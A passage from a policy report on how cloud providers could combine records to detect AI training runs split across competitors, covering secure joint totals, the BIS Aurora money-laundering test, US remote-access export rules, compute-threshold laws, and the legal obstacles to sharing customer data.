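Provider A's shares add up to 202, and the last two digits give its true figure, 2. Server 1 receives only 37, which could be part of any figure. When the servers add their three sums, they get 110. The last two digits give the total, 10, or 10^26 operations, which the servers have found without receiving any provider's figure.

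The servers can keep even the total hidden by running a longer calculation on the shares, which compares the total with the threshold and produces only a yes or a no. If a customer's total is above the threshold, the providers concerned learn that they have to report. Otherwise, nobody learns anything more about the total.

The servers also have to add up each customer's shares without having the customers' names. The providers can label the shares with disguised identifiers. If all five raise a customer's identifier to their secret powers in turn, the result is the same number whichever provider started. The labels would show the servers how many providers each customer uses, but not who the customer is. The figures stay secret as long as at least one server keeps its shares separate from the others'.

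With joint totals, providers don't need to choose a minimum size for the customers they list. Small customers stay hidden, so every provider can include all its GPU customers, and a run divided among ten providers is no harder to add up than one divided between two.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to notice. Suppose a customer has used 1.6 × 10^25 operations at each of five providers, for a total of 8 × 10^25. Three providers report 1.6 × 10^25, but two calculate from peak chip speed and report 4 × 10^25 each. The joint total is then 1.28 × 10^26, so the servers wrongly report that the customer has crossed the threshold. The individual figures are hidden, so nobody can spot the two that are too high. The providers would need a common rule for counting operations and a way to reopen the calculation when a customer disputes the result.

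Even a correct total might combine several runs, so an investigator would still need to look for a checkpoint or shared traffic.

### What pooling achieved in a test with 29 banks

Banks have faced the same problem for decades, because people who launder money often spread it across several institutions. In Project Aurora, the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, tested how much banks would gain from combining their records. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries.

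BIS then added two types of money laundering. In one, money passed through several layers of accounts before it came together again. The other was smurfing, which can spread small payments over many accounts and several days. BIS compared fixed rules, like those many banks use today, with four machine-learning models. It gave each method the records of one institution, one country or all six countries.

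Fixed rules found at most 25% of the launderers when each institution worked alone. The best machine-learning model, designed to analyse networks, found about 80% when it had all the institutions' records.

BIS then repeated the test with measures to protect privacy:

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Fewer false alarms than with fixed rules at each bank |
|---|---|---|
| Banks pool records within each country | About 60% | Close to 80% |
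| Banks also train a joint model across borders | About 70% | Over 75% |
| Banks pool records across all six countries | About 75% | About 80% |
| Banks share only updates to a joint model | Between 60% and 70% | About 40% |

BIS concluded that pooling can find up to three times as many launderers as fixed rules at separate banks. But the pooled arrangements also used machine learning, which found more than twice as many launderers as the fixed rules even without pooling.

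The results for false alarms better separate the effect of machine learning from the effect of pooling records. For every 100 false alarms under the fixed rules, machine learning produced about 60 when institutions worked separately and about 25 when each country's records were combined. So pooling helped a great deal, but it doesn't account for the whole improvement.

In the last arrangement in the table, the banks kept their transactions to themselves and exchanged only what their models had learned. Each bank became better at recognising suspicious accounts, but false alarms fell no further than when banks used machine learning separately, and the arrangement could miss connections between launderers at different banks. Cloud providers that shared a classifier for training jobs would probably get the same result. Each might become better at recognising that its own customer was training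 a model, but none would learn that Lab and Venture were training the same one.

Privacy protection reduced the share of launderers found with all countries' records from about 80% to about 75%. BIS had hoped to use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, for all the data. But the encrypted transactions were too large to process, even on machines with up to 70 GB of memory, so BIS encrypted only the sensitive identity data and added random noise to the rest. Providers would have less trouble with size, since a register of GPU customers might have hundreds or thousands of entries instead of millions of payments. BIS did not test private set intersection or secure multi-party computation in this project.

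The artificial data also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because every institution used the same format, no fields were missing, and the launderers did not change their methods. BIS called for large trials with real data. In a later project, Hertha, BIS studied how payment systems could spot financial crime with as little data as possible.

### How American banks share suspicions

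American banks can already exchange information about suspected money laundering under Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The section's safe harbor protects banks that follow the rules from liability to customers for sharing. Participation is voluntary, but FinCEN's *Information Sharing Under Section 314(b)* explains that institutions have to register first.

According to FinCEN's *314(b) Participation and Reporting*, more than 7,000 institutions had registered by the end of 2020. Of these, 4,279 were banks or credit unions, and the rest included casinos, insurers and securities firms.

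| Year | Suspicious activity reports that mention 314(b) | Institutions that filed them |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 14,997 | 1,033 |
| 2019 | 15,861 | 1,236 |
| 2020 | 17,384 | 1,523 |

Use was growing, but only about one in five registered institutions filed such a report in 2020. Others may have exchanged information that never led to a report. About 14% of the 2020 reports (2,417) cited suspected structuring.

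The program works like the direct queries described above. A bank investigating a customer asks another bank what it knows. Sometimes the answer helps the first bank complete its report. Other times the question prompts the second bank to examine its own records and file a report about activity it might otherwise have missed. FinCEN counts both kinds of case but does not say how often a request produced neither result, and its figures do not show how many laundering networks the banks never suspected.

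Even with legal protection, many banks were reluctant to share because they were unsure whether the safe harbor covered fraud as well as money laundering. In June 2026, FinCEN issued new guidance saying that it does. *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b) information sharing includes fraud* (2026), by the law firm McDermott, explains that banks may share personal details, alerts from their monitoring systems and surveillance footage, even while the activity is still going on. A bank may also warn another bank that has no known connection to the customer.

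Banks still cannot reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, except to others involved in a joint report. The safe harbor covers foreign institutions only if they are subject to certain American anti-money-laundering rules. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* reports that no court has tested FinCEN's reading of the law on fraud, and that some experts want Congress to settle the question.

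### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Two banks can easily find the same payment in their records because a transfer normally carries the account numbers of the sender and the recipient. A cloud provider's flow record identifies the two ends only by their network addresses, and a provider may give the same address to another customer the next day. To get the equivalent of a bank's transfer record, both providers would have to add the customer's identity from their own logs.

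A dollar is also worth the same at every bank, whereas two providers can report very different numbers of operations for the same job. Many payments pass through a central system that records transactions between different banks, but there is no such central record of internet traffic between two providers.

It is also less clear when a cloud provider should become suspicious. Banks share information under Section 314(b) when they suspect a crime, but renting 5,800 GPUs is legitimate, and so is renting from several providers. If cloud providers also waited for a suspicion before asking one another questions, they would probably miss most divided runs. Regular reports or joint totals would suit them better.

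The providers' task is easier than the banks' in one respect. There are thousands of banks, but relatively few companies can supply thousands of advanced GPUs, and those companies have few enough large customers that a person could review each match.

The providers' main disadvantage is legal. When Egan and Heim proposed information sharing in 2023, they thought providers might need a new law to protect them from claims of breaking competition rules. They were somewhat encouraged by an earlier statement from US competition authorities that properly designed exchanges about cybersecurity threats were unlikely to cause concern. But a list of a competitor's largest customers is more commercially sensitive than a warning about a computer virus.

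## Which laws require or hinder adding up compute?

The main laws on AI computing do not require competing providers to combine their records of a customer. A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 adds up the chips that Chinese customers can use at one data center or a network of them. Laws in the EU, California and New York count all the computing that goes into a model, wherever it took place, but leave the developer to add it up. Providers that wanted to share records voluntarily would face several legal obstacles. Perhaps the most awkward is a US law that limits what they can disclose to the government but not to each other.

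### From exporting chips to renting them

US export controls used to cover the sale of advanced chips abroad, but not their rental. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, traces this to January 2009, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that cloud computing fell outside its rules. BIS repeated that view in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country.

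The Bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), still works by controlling chips. An exporter needs a licence to send them to a data center abroad if it knows that the data center will give certain companies access to a large amount of computing power. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), but China has by far the largest AI industry among them.

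The duty continues after delivery, so if a data center later starts serving such a customer, its owner, operator or another party making the transfer must then get a licence. A covered chip also remains subject to the rule inside a foreign-made server, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the rule covers overseas data centers. A chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so a Chinese company that rents chips there seems to fall outside the licence requirement.

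### What the 12 million threshold measures

The licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16-bit precision, this gives

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 757.6

A customer with access to 758 H100s is therefore just above the threshold. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough. The 2,000 or more B200s that ByteDance rented in Norway come to at least six times the threshold.

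This threshold, like the rate threshold in Seferis and Fist's method, is based on computing power, not the total operations performed in a training run. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly.

It also makes linking unnecessary for large parts of a run. Each parallel part of the running example uses 5,800 H100s, or about 92 million TPP. If the developer had its headquarters in China, each of the five data centers would be far above the threshold by itself, and its operator would only need to identify the customer's ultimate parent.

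### What an operator has to find out

Data centers and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies from the listed countries. This check is broader than the licence test. For example, a company that is 40% Chinese-owned needs no licence if its headquarters and ultimate parent are elsewhere, but the operator must still look into the Chinese stake.

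Chip sellers already had to make similar checks. In June 2026, the Bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* tells exporters to identify the buyer's parent before shipping, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) adds that they should trace the ultimate beneficial owners. The November rule extends the same concern to companies that rent chips.

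The rule depends on what the exporter or operator knows, but "knowledge" has a wide meaning in export law. Dorsey's *Commerce extends US export control restrictions* (2025) explains that it includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under the regulations, knowledge is also inferred when a company deliberately avoids the facts. An operator would have a weak defence if it saw a customer's staff log in from Beijing and chose not to ask who owns the customer.

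The rule also covers indirect access and computing supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, which suggests that chips rented through a reseller count. The operator still has to find out who the reseller's clients are, and a court would have to decide how much the operator should have asked.

One exception requires the operator to know what the chips are doing. The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,500 H100s and says 800 of them run such a system. If the operator can subtract those 800, the remaining 700 are below the threshold. But those 800 chips could train a language model the following week. The classifiers described earlier were built for a different task, distinguishing training from other work, and recommender systems need training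 too.

### Three ways to divide 1,000 chips

Suppose a Chinese group rents 1,000 H100s abroad in two lots of 500. Each lot's TPP of 7.92 million is below the threshold, but their combined TPP of 15.84 million is above it.

| How the group divides the chips | Does the rule add the two lots? | Who can see the total? |
|---|---|---|
| One company rents at two networked sites of one operator | Yes, if the sites count as "linked data centers" | The operator |
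| Two subsidiaries rent at one site | Probably | The operator, once it knows who owns both |
| One company rents from two competitors whose sites are not connected | No | Only the customer, unless the competitors share records |

In the first case, the answer depends on how closely the sites work together. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls on one campus that run jobs as a single cluster should meet this description. Two regions of a large cloud provider are harder to classify. Providers usually design regions to fail independently, which suggests that the regions are separate, but providers also connect them by private networks and let customers copy data between them. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether the rule would add them together.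 Either way, the operator has the records to calculate the total.

The treatment of the two subsidiaries depends on whether the threshold applies to everything a data center supplies to Chinese companies or to each company separately. The Bureau's introduction to the rule refers in some places to "companies" with headquarters in the listed countries and in others to "an entity". Among law firms, Morrison Foerster uses the plural and Wiley the singular. If the threshold applies to the total, the operator adds the two subsidiaries' computing together and has to establish only that each has a Chinese parent, not necessarily the same one. If it applies to each company separately, neither subsidiary reaches it alone. The Bureau could still argue that the computing supplied to both is "for" the parent, but it would need evidence of who benefits.

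In the third case, the rule provides no way to reach a combined total. The two competitors each supply 500 chips, at sites that do not share resources. Neither needs a licence or has to ask the other about its customers. A manufacturer that sold chips to both would know how many each had bought, but not necessarily who was renting them.

The outcome is less clear if the customer connects the two sites itself. Morrison Foerster says that data centers can be linked through digital connections. A low-communication training run sends updates between sites every half hour or so, so the sites arguably share a workload. But the definition seems to describe facilities that operate as a unit, and two competitors do not operate as a unit just because a customer sends data between them. Even on the broader reading, each operator would know only about its own 500 chips and some unexplained traffic, which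 is probably too little to count as knowledge.

### Existing services and objections to the rule

Data centers that already supplied large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives the deadline as February 17, 2027. Data centers that miss it "face future export restrictions", which could mean losing access to new chips.

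Lawyers object to this part in particular, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable". The chips in question are already abroad, and the Bureau's own opinions had placed cloud services outside export controls, so it is unclear why continuing a service should need an export licence. An operator that expects to buy more Nvidia chips may still comply, even if it thinks it would win in court, because it has a strong reason to avoid future restrictions. Morrison Foerster also encourages companies to comment on the threshold and how the rule adds sites together.

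Other critics question how the government made the rule. Commerce issued it without the usual prior notice and comment, relying on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau had said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau had not written.

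The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and run the finished models abroad. If they do, the rule would move some training to places where US officials have even less access to records.

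The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and agencies usually answer them in a final rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, justifies the rule in general terms, saying that companies should not be able to use data centers in third countries to get around restrictions on American technology. ("Super intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for artificial intelligence in its regulations.) The rule also has support in Congress, where John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed it as an important step in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

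### Bills in Congress on remote access

In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau control remote access to chips as well as their movement. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it lapsed because the Senate did not act. The 2026 bill seems not to have become law before the November rule, which still relies on the 2018 act and on transfers of chips. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

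The bill would strengthen the Bureau's legal authority, particularly over chips already abroad. It would not by itself require two competitors to add up what they rent to the same customer. The Bureau would have to write that requirement into a rule and then collect the records.

### Customer checks in two other US rules

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have improved customer records by requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The records would have included names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and network addresses, which are most of the fields needed to link records. Providers would also have had to report to the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity.

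The proposal rested on two executive orders, from January 2021 and October 2023. The revocation of the second order in January 2025 removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The department had not finished the rule by then, and the rule appears never to have taken effect. It would have solved only part of the problem, because each provider would have kept its own customer file and would have had to recognise a large training run before reporting it. The identity checks would not have covered American developers.

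A narrower set of customer checks did take effect, on January 15, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows exporters to apply for licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China, applications the Bureau would previously have refused by default. The exporter must describe how the buyer checks its own customers. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) explains that these checks are meant to stop unauthorised parties, such as companies on US prohibited lists or with ties to foreign militaries, from using the chips remotely.

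The exporter must also list every intended remote user that is located in, or has its ultimate parent in, one of eight countries, including China and Russia. The Bureau could compare the lists from different licence applications and notice that one company intends to rent from two buyers. Of the rules described here, this one comes closest to letting an authority see across competing cloud companies. But the list doesn't have to include how much computing each user will rent, and it covers only plans at the time of the application. A customer that signs up later would appear only if the Bureau required updates.

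If the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights (the trained parameters) to an end user not disclosed in the licence application, unless the Bureau authorises it. A checkpoint contains those weights, so handing one to an undisclosed company would break this condition, though moving one between two accounts of the same disclosed company apparently would not.

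### Laws that count the whole training run

The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set thresholds for a model's total training compute. None of them makes an exception for computing bought from several suppliers, so dividing a run among five providers does not change the total. (The EU act uses the word "provider" for the company that develops a model.)

| Law | Threshold | What counts | Running example |
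|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | All training of the model, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data | About ten times the threshold |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | Just below the threshold before fine-tuning |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | More than 10^26 | Much the same as in California | The same |

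Under EU law, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. Even a fifth of the compute in the running example is twice the EU threshold. A provider that measured a single part well would therefore have reason to think the law covered its customer, provided all the operations went into one model.

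The American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Before rounding, the running example's total is 9.963 × 10^25 operations, which is 3.7 × 10^23 short, so fine-tuning that added 0.4% would take the model over the threshold. In a case this close, the result can depend on the method of counting. A provider's estimate from chip-hours could not show which side of the threshold the model is on, since it might be wrong by a factor of two or more.

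*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates include only the final pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, but the EU and California both count more. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines that let developers calculate training compute from either the hardware or the model, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

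California's definition also covers a model that passes from one company to another. If Lab trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and Sister continued with another 5 × 10^25, Sister would have to count both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law applies its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting the revenue of affiliates under common control. A large company therefore can't avoid those duties by giving the work to a small subsidiary.

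These laws avoid the linking problem, but a developer's own total is hard to check. The law journal article lists the ability to verify compute after training as one advantage of a threshold. Verification is easier when one supplier has all the bills. With five suppliers, an authority would first have to learn who they were, and none of the three laws requires cloud providers to regularly send customer records to a regulator. The EU requires developers to document the number of operations and the training time, and the Commission can ask for those documents. A state attorney general could also demand records in an investigation, but would need a reason to open one.

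The article recommends using a compute threshold to select models for closer examination, not to measure their danger. A doubtful total from linked jobs could therefore lead to questions for the developer before anyone alleged a violation. The same response would be sensible for a possible match between two providers' records.

### Can competitors exchange customer records?

No general rule bans all sharing of customer information between cloud companies, but competition law makes it risky for each provider to send its rivals a list of its large customers and how much they buy.

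In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts decide whether an exchange of information is illegal by looking at the structure of the market and the kind of information, and they are most suspicious of current, detailed data in markets with few sellers. A list of who is renting 5,800 GPUs this month is current and detailed, and the market has few sellers. A provider that knew a customer was already committed elsewhere might offer that customer a worse price.

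US authorities withdrew their policy statements on safer ways to exchange data in 2023. The statements were written for health care, but other industries also relied on them. Under them, the authorities would normally not challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data was at least three months old, and at least five companies took part, with none contributing more than a quarter of the data. The statements would have been a poor fit for training runs anyway, because a 100-day run would be nearly over before data from its first day was old enough to share.

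EU competition law offers a closer precedent. In 2006, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Spanish register, run by Asnef-Equifax, that let lenders see how much a borrower already owed. The court held that such a register does not in principle restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders can't identify one another through it, and all lenders can use it on equal terms. A compute register could meet the second condition by reporting a customer's total without naming the sellers, as the joint calculations described earlier would. The first condition would be harder to meet because a few companies dominate the cloud market.

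Agreeing on how to respond to a total carries a legal risk beyond that of sharing it. If five providers jointly decided to cut off a customer, a court might treat this as a boycott, even if their motive was safety. Each provider would be legally safer making its own decision, or reporting to an authority that decides for all of them.

### A US law that favours competitors over the government

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, including most GPU rental companies, from disclosing the content of customers' files to anyone without the customer's consent or another exception. Adding up compute does not require that content, so this prohibition is not much of an obstacle.

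The act lets a provider give other customer records to "any person other than a governmental entity". The provider can't voluntarily give them to a US federal or state agency unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or an emergency that threatens someone's life. The act would therefore let Provider A tell Provider B how many chips Lab rents, but would not let it volunteer that number to the Commerce Department.

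Reporting to government is therefore the legally riskier design, though it is usually assumed to be the safer one. With a subpoena, the government can still compel disclosure of a customer's name, address, session times, network addresses and payment details. More detailed records, such as logs of data transfers, normally require a warrant or a court order, and the order requires specific facts that connect the records to a criminal investigation. An agency that wanted to search the traffic of 200 lawful customers for a divided training run would not have such facts. It would need the customers' consent or a new statute, because an agency's regulation can't override an act of Congress.

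### Personal data and confidential contracts

Privacy law is a smaller obstacle than providers may fear, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, not companies. It normally doesn't cover a company number, an ultimate parent or a count of operations. It does cover the names of directors, signatories and individual users, as well as network addresses that can be traced to a person. A provider can share these personal details if it has a lawful ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. It would have to show that it needed to share them, which would be difficult if a company number served the same purpose.

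The legal status of traffic records is less certain. EU rules on electronic communications protect data about who communicated with whom over public networks, but lawyers could disagree about whether those rules cover a cloud provider's own flow records. This uncertainty is a reason to get legal advice and share as little as possible, but it doesn't mean that sharing is illegal.

Since April 2025, the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) has banned or restricted certain transactions that give China and several other countries access to Americans' sensitive personal data, but it would rarely matter here. For ordinary identifiers, such as names linked to device or account details, it applies only to data on more than 100,000 people, and a register of a few hundred companies would be far below that number. Data about US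 government staff or sites has no minimum quantity, so providers would still need to check for it before letting a Chinese cloud company join.

Contracts are often the more immediate barrier. In cloud agreements, providers commonly promise to keep a customer's information confidential unless the law requires disclosure. Voluntarily sharing it with a competitor would break that promise, and the customer could sue for damages. Providers can fix this by asking for consent in new contracts, which would also satisfy the Stored Communications Act. This would take longer with the largest developers, whose contracts run for years, and a customer with several competing suppliers could refuse. A customer's consent also does not protect providers from competition law, since an exchange can harm other customers too.

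### When two countries' laws conflict

A provider may face an order from one government that another government forbids it to obey. Under the GDPR, a provider can give personal data to a foreign court or agency that demands it only if the demand rests on an international agreement or the provider has another ground for the transfer. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with European or national law.

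China's Data Security Law is stricter, prohibiting organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese parent might cite this law as the reason it can't answer questions from a Norwegian data centre operator on behalf of the US Commerce Department. The operator would then have to refuse the customer, seek a licence or risk a violation. The November rule makes refusal fairly likely, because an operator that still suspects a Chinese parent may already have "knowledge" in the legal sense.

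These conflicts mostly concern records that cross a border. A provider can often reduce them by calculating a customer's total compute in the country where the records are stored and sending only the total. This doesn't settle which authority may receive the total.

### What a sharing law would need

A law requiring competitors to add up compute would have to remove the real prohibitions on doing so and give cautious companies enough legal certainty to take part.

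| Provision | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A short, fixed list of fields: company number, ultimate parent, operations and dates | Keeps prices, spare capacity and most personal data out of the exchange |
| One method of counting operations | Prevents false totals when providers measure differently |
| A competition exemption for the exchange alone | Allows totals without allowing agreements on prices or on whom to serve |
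| Express permission to report to a named agency | Overrides the Stored Communications Act for these fields |
| Protection from customers' lawsuits when a provider follows the rules | Removes the risk from confidentiality clauses |
| A ban on commercial use, with a date for deletion | Stops sales teams from using competitors' customer lists |
| A customer's right to see and challenge a link | Corrects false links, including those caused by resellers |
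| Agreements with other governments | Gives providers a lawful way to send totals across borders |

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is another precedent, besides the banking law described earlier, for the competition exemption and the protection from lawsuits. It gave companies both when they shared technical signs of cyberattacks, and it required them to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The act does not cover large GPU orders, because they are not signs of an attack. Congress also gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Providers would be reluctant to build a shared register if their legal protection could lapse during a training run.
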